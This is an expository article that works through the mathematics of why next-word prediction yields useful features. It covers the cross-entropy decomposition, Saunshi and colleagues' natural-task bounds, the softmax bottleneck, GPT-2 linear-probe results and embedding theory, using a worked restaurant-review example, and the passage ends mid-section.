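# Why predicting words yields useful features: mathematical accounts from conditional probabilities and latent variables

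## What a language model is trained to predict, and what makes a feature useful

A language model is a computer program that takes part of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next or fill a gap. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters so that the words that actually occur in a large body of text get higher probability. To make its predictions, the model turns the text into lists of numbers, called features, which also help with tasks it was not trained to do.

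In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) took a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's next-word predictor from 2019, and kept all its parameters fixed. They then fitted a linear classifier to the 768 numbers that the model computes from a text. On sentences from film reviews, the classifier told positive from negative with 87.5% accuracy, compared with 91.4% when the whole model was retrained for the task. The model had therefore learned most of what the task required before it was trained on any labels. Researchers have tried to explain this with two families of mathematical accounts, both of which start from an exact description of what pre-training rewards.

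### Tokens, contexts and two objectives

A model reads text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that it averages about 4.57 bytes (roughly, characters) of English per token. Theorists mostly write "word" for "token", but their arguments do not depend on the difference.

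The context is the part of the text that the model may use for a given prediction. In next-token prediction, it is all the preceding tokens. Predicting one token at a time still gives the probability of a whole text, which equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The GPT models and nearly all current chatbots start from this objective, sometimes with small additions. For instance, DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens and added a second, lower-weighted loss for predicting one token further ahead.

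Masked-token prediction hides some tokens and has the model predict them from the remaining tokens on both sides. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, use the proverb "The early bird catches the worm". If "early" and "worm" are hidden, the model must assign a probability to each from the other four words. It predicts the two separately, so it predicts "worm" without using "early". Google's BERT made this objective popular for encoders, which are models that turn text into vectors for other programs to use. More recently, in the experiments of *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), next-token training followed by masked training worked better than masked training alone.

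In the theory, the two objectives differ only in what counts as context. Here s is a context and p*(w | s) is the true conditional distribution, which gives the probability that word w fills the open position given everything in s. This probability is defined relative to a population of text, which in practice is the training corpus. Baptista and colleagues point out that developers filter and reweight their web text, so its distribution differs from that of human writing in general.

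### A review with a hidden verdict

An artificial example is small enough to follow all the way through. A restaurant review has a hidden verdict, good or bad, and the two are equally likely. The next word in the review is "delicious", "bland" or "The", with these probabilities:

| Next word | If the verdict is good | If the verdict is bad |
|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| bland | 0.1 | 0.3 |
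| The | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Including "The" makes the example more realistic because, as Saunshi and colleagues note, words that merely start a new sentence are far more probable than words that reveal a reviewer's opinion.

The verdict is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps to generate the text. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives topic, sentiment, syntactic role and tense as other examples. A reader can infer something about the verdict from the text. Let q be the posterior probability of "good", meaning its probability given the text so far. If that text is four times as probable in a good review as in a bad one, Bayes' rule turns the even starting odds into q = 0.8.

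Assume also that the verdict is the only link between the earlier text and the next word. Then the true next-word probabilities are averages of the two columns, with weights q and 1 − q:

p*(delicious) = 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.2q

p*(bland) = 0.1q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 − 0.2q

p*(The) = 0.6

At q = 0.8 this gives (0.26, 0.14, 0.6). A model that predicts these three probabilities in every such context has made full use of the verdict, although the verdict is not stated in any training text.

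### Why the loss leads to p*

Pre-training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(w | s) over the contexts and words of the corpus, where p is the model's prediction. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Fix one context. Adding and subtracting log p* inside the average splits the loss in two:

cross-entropy = average of −log p* + average of log(p*/p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The averages run over words drawn from p*. The first term is the entropy of the next word, which the model cannot affect. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls it the irreducible error because it reflects information that the context lacks. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −log(p/p*) is at least −log of the average of p/p*, and the latter average is at most 1. Equality requires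 p = p*, so the true conditional distribution is the unique minimiser in every context that has positive probability in the corpus. The argument does not determine what the model predicts in contexts that never occur there.

The divergence, averaged over contexts, is the model's excess loss ε, which is how far its cross-entropy is above the lowest achievable value. Real training uses finite text, usually with only one continuation for each long context. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, instead averages over the whole population of texts and calls this an idealisation, but a reasonable one at modern data sizes.

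An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over V tokens has a loss of ln V (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*). That is 11.8 nats for a vocabulary of 128,000 and 1.099 for the three words in the review example. In contexts with q = 0.8, a model that has learned only how common each word is across all reviews predicts (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and has a loss of 0.950. The best possible prediction, (0.26, 0.14, 0.6), has a loss of 0.932. Learning the word frequencies therefore reduces the loss by 0.148 nats, and using the evidence about the verdict reduces it by another 0.018, about an eighth as much. Even when the review leaves no doubt about the verdict (q = 1), the second reduction is only 0.052. Using sentiment lowers the loss only a little, by slightly improving the predicted probabilities of a few words.

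### From features to predictions

Neural language models do not store a table of probabilities. They compute a vector f(s) of d numbers from the context, and a final layer, the softmax head, turns it into predictions. Here "features" means this vector f(s) just before the output layer. The head holds one vector φ_w for each word, and together these vectors form the matrix Φ of output embeddings. The inner product f(s)·φ_w is the word's score, or logit. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum:

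p(w | s) = exp(f(s)·φ_w) / Σ_v exp(f(s)·φ_v)

Two features are enough in the review example. Let the entries of f(s) be ln(p*(delicious)/0.6) and ln(p*(bland)/0.6), and let the output embeddings be (1, 0) for "delicious", (0, 1) for "bland" and (0, 0) for "The". At q = 0.8, the features are about (−0.84, −1.46), and softmax gives exactly the probabilities (0.26, 0.14, 0.6).

Real models have far fewer features than tokens in their vocabulary. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 7,168 features for 128,000 tokens. The matrix of logits for all contexts therefore has rank at most d, the number of features. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) discusses this restriction, which is usually called the softmax bottleneck. Such a model may be unable to match p* exactly, however long it trains.

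A short calculation by Saunshi and colleagues shows what the model can still match. With p and p* written as vectors with one entry per word, the derivative of the loss with respect to f(s) is Φp − Φp*. If there are best possible features for a given Φ, the derivative is zero at those features, so Φp = Φp*. The product Φp is the average output embedding under the model's prediction, so the optimal model gets this d-dimensional average right but can be wrong about p* in all the directions that Φ maps to zero.

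### What counts as useful

A feature vector cannot contain more information about the verdict than the review does. Majumdar makes the general point with the data processing inequality, by which each step of computation from the input can lose information about the target but never add any. Features are useful when they put the information in a form that a very simple program can read off, ideally after training on only a few labelled examples, even though the raw text is always at least as informative.

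The standard test is the linear probe. The experimenter freezes the model, collects features for labelled texts and fits one weight vector v so that the sign of v·f(s) predicts the label. The lower the classification loss that the best v achieves, the more useful the features are for the task. With the two hand-made features above, v = (1, −1) works because the first feature exceeds the second exactly when q is above one half. Some theorists attach the probe to the model's predicted probabilities instead of f(s), which Wei, Xie and Ma (2022) call head tuning in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*.

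Prompt tuning also freezes the model, but trains a few extra vectors placed before the embedded input, and usually a classifier at the output. These vectors need not correspond to any real words. Ordinary prompting uses real words and no training. For example, Xiao and Zhu append "I'm" to an enthusiastic comment about food and check whether the model continues with "happy" or "glad". Fine-tuning updates the model's own parameters on labelled data.

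Fine-tuning is common in practice and usually more accurate than probing or prompting, but the theory covers it least. Wei and colleagues explain that analysing it would require knowing what the weights look like, whereas they can treat the model as a black box when studying probes and prompts. Most of the theorems therefore concern frozen models. These are still informative, because a probe's success must come from what pre-training left in the features, while a fine-tuned model may have learned the task afresh.

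### The puzzle, and two answers

The loss depends only on the predicted probabilities and the words that occur, not on task labels. The features affect it only through the predictions, so two models with identical predictions have identical losses even if their features differ. For example, doubling f and halving Φ changes the features but not the predictions or the loss. Xiao and Zhu remark that there is no gold standard for a good encoder vector, so developers add a softmax layer on top of the encoder and train the model to predict masked words. They then discard that layer and keep the encoder, whose vectors the loss never measured directly.

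In September 2026, Wang still called the connection between good predictions and a readable verdict "incompletely understood". Trained models also compute features that they don't need for predicting the very next token, a converse puzzle that Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) study in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

The first family of accounts starts from the task. Saunshi and colleagues observe that many classification problems can be recast as sentence completion. For example, one can classify a review by comparing the probability that "delicious" comes next with the probability of "bland". They call a task natural if a linear function of p*, the true next-word probabilities, solves it in this way. A model whose predictions are close to p* must then nearly solve the task too, and its excess loss limits how much worse it can do. This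 account needs no theory of how text is generated, but it assumes that the task can be solved from next-word probabilities, which has to be tested by experiment for each task.

Wei and colleagues, in the second family, start from the text and assume that hidden variables generate it. They also assume that the task label depends on the posterior over those variables, as a verdict on the review depends on q. A table like the one above converts the posterior into word probabilities, and if its columns differ enough, one can recover the posterior from p*. Within this model of text, one can therefore prove what Saunshi and colleagues assume. But the proof depends on the model, and real reviews have far more than one hidden variable and a table that nobody has.

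## Classification tasks that next-word probabilities can solve

Saunshi and colleagues suggest using the true next-word probabilities p* to classify film reviews, calling a review positive if ":)" is a more probable continuation than ":(" and negative otherwise. However, words that start a new sentence take most of the probability after a review, so a prompt helps. Adding "This movie is" to the end of every review makes adjectives such as "good" and "boring" likely continuations. For news articles, "This article is about" serves the same purpose.

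Each of these rules gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, multiplies each weight by the word's probability, and checks the sign of the sum. In the first rule, ":)" has weight 1, ":(" has weight −1 and every other word has weight 0. A finer rule could give "amazing" a larger weight than "good". Each rule is thus a linear classifier on the vector p*, which lets us define the loose idea of sentence completion precisely.

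### Natural tasks

Let y be the correct label of a text, either 1 or −1, and let v be a vector with one weight per word. The classifier's score is v·p*. The hinge loss is 1 − y(v·p*) when that number is positive and zero otherwise, so the loss is zero once the score has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1. Saunshi and colleagues call a task (τ, B)-natural if some v with no weight larger than B in absolute value has an average hinge loss of at most τ on p*.

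Without the limit B, a task would count as natural even if the only word that distinguished the classes had a probability of one in a billion after positive reviews and two in a billion after negative ones. A weight of several billion could exploit that difference in p*, but even a tiny error in a real model's predictions would obscure it.

In the restaurant-review example, suppose the text so far always makes the verdict fairly clear, with q = 0.9 in half the reviews and q = 0.1 in the other half. When q = 0.9, "delicious" has probability 0.28 and "bland" has 0.12, a difference of 0.16. When q = 0.1, the difference is −0.16. Weights of 6.25 for "delicious" and −6.25 for "bland" turn these differences into scores of 1 and −1. Nine reviews in ten then have zero loss. The tenth, whose verdict contradicts the evidence, has a loss of 2, so the average loss is 0.2, and no classifier can do better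 from this evidence. The task is (0.2, 6.25)-natural. Reducing the weights to B = 2.5 shrinks the scores to ±0.4 and raises the loss to 0.68.

### From excess loss to classification loss

A real model supplies p instead of p*, and it learned p from a corpus that contains many texts other than reviews. The overlap coefficient γ measures the mismatch between the corpus and the task. It is the largest fraction such that every text is at least γ times as probable in the pre-training distribution as in the task distribution. If 1% of the corpus is drawn from the task distribution, γ is at least 0.01.

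The first theorem of Saunshi and colleagues covers any (τ, B)-natural task and any model with excess loss ε. The best linear classifier on the model's probabilities p has a loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

The result does not depend on how the model computes p, so it holds for a table of word counts as well as for a neural network. The proof takes the classifier v that works on p*, applies it unchanged to p, and uses three inequalities to bound how much worse it performs.

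The hinge loss never changes by more than the score does (mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz, and the logistic loss is another example). Replacing p* with p therefore raises the loss by at most the average size of v·(p − p*) over the task's texts. By Jensen's inequality, an average size is at most the square root of the average square:

increase in loss ≤ √(task average of (v·(p − p*))²)

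This average runs over the task's texts, whereas pre-training controls errors over the corpus. No text is more than 1/γ times as probable in the task as in the corpus, and squares are never negative, so

task average of (v·(p − p*))² ≤ (1/γ) × corpus average of (v·(p − p*))²

The last step connects the score to the cross-entropy. Since no weight exceeds B, the error in the score is at most B times the sum of |p − p*| over all words. Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum by √(2 KL(p*‖p)). Squaring gives

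(v·(p − p*))² ≤ 2B² KL(p*‖p)

and the corpus average of the divergence is ε. Putting the three together gives the theorem.

For the restaurant task with γ = 0.01, the added term is √(7,812.5 ε). It stays below 0.1 only if ε is below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ nats, which is a very strict requirement.

Some of this strictness is unavoidable. A model that ignores the verdict always predicts (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and its excess loss on these reviews is 0.033 nats per prediction. Suppose a model does this in one review out of eight and predicts everything else in the corpus perfectly. Its classification loss rises by 0.1, but its excess loss averaged over the corpus is only 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ nats, because reviews are 1% of the text. The theorem's limit is about thirty times lower, so a worst-case guarantee for this task could loosen it by at most that factor.

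However, many models with a much larger ε are just as useful, because a probe learns new weights instead of reusing the old ones as the proof does. For example, a model might predict 0.201 for "delicious" and 0.199 for "bland" when q = 0.9, and the reverse when q = 0.1. Its cross-entropy is barely lower than that of a model that ignores the verdict, but weights of ±500 turn its predictions into scores of ±1 again, and the classification loss returns to 0.2.

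### Models with fewer features than words

Because of the softmax bottleneck, part of a neural model's ε may never disappear. The second theorem removes this part by requiring the model to capture only what the output embeddings Φ can express.

The vector Φp is the average output embedding under the model's own prediction. Saunshi and colleagues call its entries conditional mean features. A probe with weights λ computes λ·Φp, a weighted sum of the word probabilities in which word w has weight λ·φ_w. Two words with the same embedding must therefore get the same weight. A task is (τ, B)-natural with respect to Φ if some weights of this restricted kind, none larger than B, achieve a loss of τ on p*. For such a task, the best linear classifier on Φp has a loss of at most τ + √(2B²ε/γ). Here ε is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds the best that any features could achieve with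 this Φ.

The proof uses the slope and curvature of the loss, because Pinsker's inequality would bring the unavoidable part of ε back in. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the features is Φp − Φp*, so its slope in the direction λ is g = λ·(Φp − Φp*), which is the error in the probe's score. The curvature of the loss in that direction is the variance of λ·φ_w over words drawn from the model's prediction, which is at most B². A downhill step of size g/B² therefore lowers the loss by at least g²/(2B²). The loss cannot fall by more than its excess, so g² is at most 2B² times the excess, which is the same form of bound that Pinsker's inequality gave.

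With the hand-made output embeddings for the restaurant reviews, the two entries of Φp are the probabilities of "delicious" and "bland", and λ = (6.25, −6.25) solves the task as before. If "delicious" and "bland" shared one embedding, the task could not be solved from Φp, which would depend only on their combined probability, and that is 0.4 for positive and negative reviews alike. Saunshi and colleagues argue informally that trained embeddings avoid this problem, because words come to share an embedding when they are near-synonyms, and a task is more likely to separate "good" from "bad" than "good" from "nice". They could not derive the best Φ for cross-entropy, which is partly why they designed Quad, an alternative objective for which they could.

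In practice nobody probes Φp. People probe f. To get from one to the other, the theory needs an assumption about the softmax denominator Z, the sum of exp(θ·φ_w) over all words for a feature vector θ. Assume that its logarithm is quadratic:

log Z(θ) = ½ θ·Aθ + b·θ + c

for some symmetric matrix A, vector b and number c. The gradient of the left side is Φp, as a one-line calculation confirms, and the gradient of the right side is Aθ + b. Hence Φp = Af + b. Any linear classifier on Φp is then also a linear classifier on f, with a different constant, and f inherits the guarantee. The assumption would be nearly true if the output embeddings were independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, with A as their covariance matrix and b as their mean.

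### What happened with GPT-2

Saunshi and colleagues tested all this on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. The model is tiny by present standards, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but the comparison between rows is still relevant to the theory. SST contains sentences from film reviews, 6,920 for training and 1,821 for testing. AG News has four topics. The prompts are the two quoted above, and each entry is the percentage of test texts that the classifier labeled correctly.

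| Input to the classifier | SST | SST with prompt | AG News | AG News with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features f (768 numbers) | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Conditional mean features Φp (768) | 83.3 | 87.3 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Probabilities of chosen words (at most 30) | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Random projection of p (768) | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
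| Fine-tuning the whole model | 91.4 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 94.4 |

The third row most directly supports sentence completion. For SST, it uses only the probabilities of fourteen hand-picked strings, including "great", "boring", "flawed" and the two emoticons. These did almost as well as all of Φp. The random projection has as many numbers as Φp and comes from the same predictions, but did much worse, so the choice of directions matters.

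The accuracies are more impressive on some tasks than on others. A classifier that used counts of words and short phrases, with no pre-training, reached 80.9% on SST, a little below Φp, and 92.4% on AG News, above f. An article's topic is easy to tell from its words, so success on AG News needs less explanation than success on SST.

In tests of the quadratic assumption, a fitted quadratic function tracked log Z closely on several datasets, but the linear relation between f and Φp, which the theory uses, held much less closely. The best linear fit missed 28% of the squared length of Φp on SST, 39% on AG News and 18% on IMDb, a set of longer film reviews. Both results are possible because two functions can have similar values but rather different gradients. These percentages may understate the error, because the squared length includes the part of Φp common to all texts, which the constant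 b can match without f.

The team also tested the square-root relationship. They trained the same architecture from scratch on IMDb and Amazon reviews, saved it at intervals during training, and plotted the logistic loss of Φp on SST against the model's cross-entropy. A curve of the form c + a√(cross-entropy − b) fitted the points reasonably well. This is a weak test, though, because the curve has three free constants, including b, the unknown minimum of the cross-entropy. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so most other curves would have been consistent with it too.

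### Whether naturalness assumes the answer

The theorem quantifies how the loss on a task depends on the error in a model's predictions. The definition of a natural task assumes that p* reveals sentiment in a simple way, but doesn't explain why text has this property.

Saunshi and colleagues do offer an informal derivation. Divide the vocabulary into indicative words, which settle the label whatever came before them, and irrelevant words, which add nothing to what the text already revealed. The probability of a positive label is then an average over possible next words, and rearranging it gives

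P(positive) − P(negative) ≈ v·p*

where the largest weight in v is at most 1/α and α is the total probability of the indicative words, assumed to be about the same after every text. So B is about 1/α. This explains why prompts help: they make indicative words more probable. As for τ, the score P(positive) − P(negative) has an expected hinge loss of 4q(1 − q) when the positive label has probability q. This is at most four times the smaller of q and 1 − q, so τ is at most four times the lowest possible error rate.

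The restaurant reviews do not satisfy the derivation's main premise, even though they are very simple. "Delicious" is three times as common in good reviews as in bad ones, but it doesn't determine whether a review is good. After a text with q = 0.1, a reader who sees "delicious" should still think the review is bad with probability 0.75. The indicative words have α = 0.4, from which the derivation predicts B = 2.5, whereas reaching the best loss requires B = 6.25. The task is still natural, but it needs larger weights than predicted, and ε has to be smaller by the square of the ratio between the two values of B.

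Experiments can test naturalness only indirectly, because they have to use a model's p in place of p*. Thirty of GPT-2's probabilities classify 82.6% of sentences correctly, so it is reasonable to infer that the true probabilities would do at least about as well. Failures are harder to interpret. On Yahoo Answers, where the task is to sort questions into ten topics, Φp reached 56.7%, against 69.2% for f and 68.5% for the word and phrase counts. Either next-word probabilities contain little information about the topic of a finished question, or they do contain it and GPT-2 was too weak to estimate them well, or Φp encodes it in a form that a linear probe cannot use. Whichever is true, the theorem does not explain why f does well on this task.

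The three inequalities never use the order of the words, so they apply equally to a hidden word in the middle of a text, although Saunshi and colleagues left guarantees for BERT to future work. Masked prediction also allows a more direct test of the sentence-completion explanation, under which most of the benefit of pre-training should come from hiding label-like words such as "great". *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021) uses a word list to separate such masks from the rest, and attributes a substantial part of the models' performance to the masks that do not resemble a classification question, so sentence completion explains only part of what masked models learn.

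### Measuring the excess loss

Applying the bound to a real model requires knowing ε. The model's cross-entropy is easy to measure, but the entropy of text isn't, because it depends on p*, and almost every long context occurs only once. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *The Coverage Principle* that nobody can estimate the divergence from an unknown data distribution, and that cross-entropy only bounds it from above. They note one exception, a student model that learns from a teacher whose probabilities are available.

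Many estimates of the entropy of text come from language models' own token probabilities, so they cannot show how far the models are from the truth. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) instead uses a language model to divide each text repeatedly into smaller coherent chunks, then calculates an entropy rate from the statistics of the resulting trees. On several datasets, this rate was close to the one from token probabilities. However, the method still relies on a language model for the chunks, and the agreement is much too rough for the restaurant example, which needs accuracy to the sixth decimal place. One can measure the difference in ε between two models on the same text with the same tokenizer, because the entropy cancels.

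In an artificial language, ε can be computed. Wang built one with 48 token types in which the next token depends on the previous three, which leaves 110,592 possible contexts, few enough to enumerate. Small transformers trained on 500,000 examples had an excess loss between 0.074 and 0.144, depending on the architecture. If such a model were used for the restaurant task with perfect overlap (γ = 1), even the lowest of these values would add 2.4 to the bound on hinge loss. A bound that high is uninformative, since a classifier that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1. Larger models trained on more data would do better, but nothing suggests that they reach 10⁻⁶ on real text.

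Statistical theory can bound the part of ε that comes from the finite size of the corpus. In *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) bound it using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise. Their bound depends on the number of training sequences, the maximum sequence length and the number of parameters. They had to handle the dependence between neighbouring tokens, because the standard theory assumes independent examples. They analyse the part of the transformer that computes features separately from the part that predicts tokens.

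*Towards Understanding Multi-Round Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives a bound on how many examples are enough to guarantee an expected next-token loss of at most ε, assuming that training finds the best fit to the data. The number grows as 1/ε², so an error a hundred times smaller takes ten thousand times as much data. The leading term is also proportional to the length of the context window. With a window of 1,000 tokens, every other model-dependent factor set to one, and ε = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, that term is about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ examples, roughly 70 times the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The comparison is rough, and real networks probably need far less data than such worst-case bounds suggest. But finite-sample theory cannot currently guarantee the ε that the classification theorem requires. It also doesn't cover the parts of ε that come from the limits of the architecture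 and from imperfect optimisation.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) finds that an easier goal, a margin loss, takes fewer samples than cross-entropy. A margin loss stops rewarding a model once the correct token leads its rivals by a set amount. This doesn't help with the restaurant reviews, because the classification theorem needs accurate probabilities for words that are never the best guess. "The" is the most probable next word whether the review is positive or negative, so a model can give it the required lead without learning whether "delicious" or "bland" is more probable.

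Even a known ε would be a poor guide for some uses. Chen and colleagues study systems that sample many responses from a model and keep the best. On a graph reasoning task, the divergence kept falling during training while success with many samples sometimes got worse. They propose measuring coverage instead, which is how often a response from the data is at least N times as probable under the true distribution as under the model. Part of their argument against cross-entropy is that errors add up over a long response. This problem does not arise for a linear probe, which reads the prediction at only one position.

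### The overlap coefficient

The coefficient γ accounts for the worst case, in which a model makes all its errors on the task's texts. If those texts are a thousandth of the corpus, their excess loss can be a thousand times the average. A single text can also make γ very small, because γ is the lowest ratio over all texts. If the task includes even one text that never occurs in the pre-training distribution, no positive γ exists and the theorem gives no guarantee.

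Prompts show how pessimistic this is. Suppose a prompt rules out "The" as the next word in the restaurant example and keeps the ratio of "delicious" to "bland" the same. The difference between the two probabilities grows from 0.16 to 0.4, and B falls from 6.25 to 2.5, which by itself lets ε be about six times larger for the same guarantee. But texts that include the prompt are rarer in the corpus. If only one review in a thousand continues with exactly the prompt's words, γ falls by a factor of a thousand, and the two changes together make the added term in the bound about 13 times larger. Yet in the GPT-2 experiments, prompts nearly always improved accuracy.

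Saunshi and colleagues therefore define a second, refined coefficient that depends on the model's actual errors. For each probe direction λ, they divide the average squared value of the error λ·(Φp − Φp*) on the task by its average squared value on the corpus. The refined coefficient is the inverse of the largest of these ratios. It is never smaller than γ, so the resulting bound is at least as tight. If the model's errors look like random noise unrelated to the context, the refined coefficient is close to 1, however rare the task's texts are.

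In the restaurant example, a coefficient of 1 would raise the permitted ε from 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ nats, which is still strict. The coefficient can't be checked on real text, because the errors are differences from p*. The assumption of random errors is also doubtful here, because a model that has not yet learned to use the verdict makes errors that depend on it, and those are the errors that hurt the probe.

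### Why f beats Φp

The theory gives a guarantee for Φp, but f did better in every column of the table. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain this.

The advantage of f over Φp must lie in the form of the information, which affects what a linear probe can extract, because the two contain the same information. Unless all the output embeddings lie in a single hyperplane, log Z is strictly convex, so its gradient, Φp, takes a different value for each f. One could therefore in principle compute f from Φp and vice versa.

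Φp is linear in probabilities, while f is linear in their logarithms. In the restaurant example, the first feature in f minus the second is ln(p(delicious)/p(bland)). Suppose two contexts both have q = 0.9, but the two opinion words share a probability of 0.4 in one, as before, and only 0.04 in the other, perhaps because the reviewer is describing the car park. The difference between the probabilities shrinks from 0.16 to 0.016, so a probe on Φp gives the second review a score ten times closer to zero. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.85 in both, so a probe on f gives both reviews the same score. The derivation of natural tasks had to assume that indicative words are about equally probable after every text, but a probe on f can often do without that assumption.

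Wang uses a similar idea to prove a guarantee for f itself. His task is to label a token from its context, such as recognising that the last word of "traveled to Jordan" is a place. Each class has words that indicate it, and the evidence for the class is the total probability of those words in that position, weighted by how strongly each one indicates the class. If the words for one class have nearly the same output embedding e, the model's evidence for that class is roughly proportional to exp(e·f)/Z. Subtracting the logarithms for two classes cancels Z and leaves a linear function of f, so the proof doesn't need to assume that log Z is quadratic.

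In the resulting bound on the probe's excess error rate, the sum of four terms is raised to a power between ½ and 1. The first term falls with the number of labelled examples, and the second is proportional to ε. The third depends on how widely the embeddings of a class's words are spread, and the fourth on how far the evidence departs from the true label probabilities. Because of the power, the dependence on ε is √ε at worst and better when few cases are ambiguous. Like naturalness earlier, the fourth term is an assumption about the task, and a better language model does not reduce it. The theorem also avoids the problem of overlap by assuming that the task's contexts follow the pre-training distribution.

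The GPT-2 results fit the explanation from logarithms. A prompt makes opinion words likely after every text, which should help Φp more than f, and it did on all six tasks tested with and without a prompt. On AG News, for example, the prompt added 3.6 percentage points for Φp and 0.4 for f. On MPQA, a set of short opinion phrases, it added 6.9 and 1.8. The gap between f and Φp also vanished in a model trained on Amazon reviews, where f reached 89.4% on SST and Φp 89.7% without any prompt. In such a corpus, more opinions usually follow an opinion. But that model also had an additional linear layer and separate input and output embeddings, so the corpus may not be the only cause.

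## Why words used in similar contexts get similar embeddings

The output embeddings Φ determine which words a probe can tell apart. The usual explanation for where training places these embeddings is the distributional hypothesis. The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words occurring in almost the same contexts have the same meaning, and that the more their contexts differ, the more their meanings differ. Nobody can prove this as stated, because "meaning" has no agreed mathematical definition. Theorists have instead proved that words with similar contexts get similar vectors, and their theorems differ mainly in how they compare contexts.

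### From neighbouring words to whole contexts

The early results concern word2vec, a 2013 program that gives each word a fixed vector. One version trains the vectors to distinguish real pairs of words, which occur near each other in text, from random pairs. It uses the inner product of two vectors as the log-odds that the pair is real. With one random pair for each real one, the best log-odds for words w and c are ln[p(w, c)/(p(w)p(c))], their pointwise mutual information (PMI). If "delicious" has probability 0.2 overall and 0.26 near "crisp", the PMI is ln 1.3, or about 0.26. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec, given enough dimensions, therefore factorises the whole table of PMI values. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) summarises and builds on this result. Two words with the same PMI for every neighbour have identical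 rows in the table, so they get the same vector as long as the neighbours' vectors span the space.

*A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) derives such vectors from a model of how text is generated. In this model, a hidden "discourse vector" c represents what the text is about and drifts slowly through d-dimensional space. Word w, with vector v_w, appears with probability proportional to exp(v_w·c). *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019), which extends the model to syntax, explains that c is equally likely to point in any direction over a long text. The model also assumes that the word vectors are spread evenly, which makes the softmax denominator nearly the same for every c.

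The hidden vector c links word vectors to PMI. Neighbouring words share nearly the same c, and the average of exp(v·c) over all directions of c is about exp(‖v‖²/2d), where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The log-probability of seeing w next to w′ is therefore about ‖v_w + v_w′‖²/2d minus a constant. Subtracting the log-probabilities of the two words on their own leaves about v_w·v_w′/d, which is their PMI. This explains why a huge PMI table might need only d dimensions, which Levy and Goldberg's result assumes.

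### The Quad objective

Both theories compare single neighbouring words, whereas a language model uses the whole preceding passage. Quad, the objective for which Saunshi and colleagues could derive the best output embeddings, handles whole contexts. It keeps the part of the cross-entropy that rewards a high score for the observed word, but replaces log Z with half the sum of the squared scores:

Quad loss = average of −f(s)·φ_w + ½‖Φᵀf(s)‖²

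Here Φᵀf(s) is the list of scores, one per word. Completing the square shows that this loss is, up to a constant, half the squared distance between the scores and p*. Quad is therefore a least-squares fit to the next-word probabilities, with scores confined to d dimensions. For a fixed Φ, setting the derivative to zero gives f = (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Φp*. (The published theorem has the exponent −½, apparently a slip, but f is a linear function of p* either way.)

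The best Φ depends on what Saunshi and colleagues call the substitutability matrix, Ω* = E[p*p*ᵀ]. Each entry is the product of two words' probabilities in a context, averaged over all contexts. The fit is best when the rows of Φ span the same space as the d eigenvectors of Ω* with the largest eigenvalues, as in principal component analysis without subtracting the mean.

Suppose two words w and w′ have the same probability in every context. Their rows in Ω* are then identical. For any eigenvector u with nonzero eigenvalue λ, each word's entry is 1/λ times the inner product of its row with u, so the two words have equal entries in u. If Φ uses only such eigenvectors, the two words get the same embedding. Conversely, identical rows in Ω* imply identical probabilities, because the average squared difference between the two words' probabilities is Ω*(w, w) − 2Ω*(w, w′) + Ω*(w′, w′), which is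 zero when the rows are identical.

Words that appear in the same contexts can still get different embeddings. If "tasty" were half as probable as "delicious" in every context, Quad would give it an embedding in the same direction but half as long.

### How Φ limits the tasks

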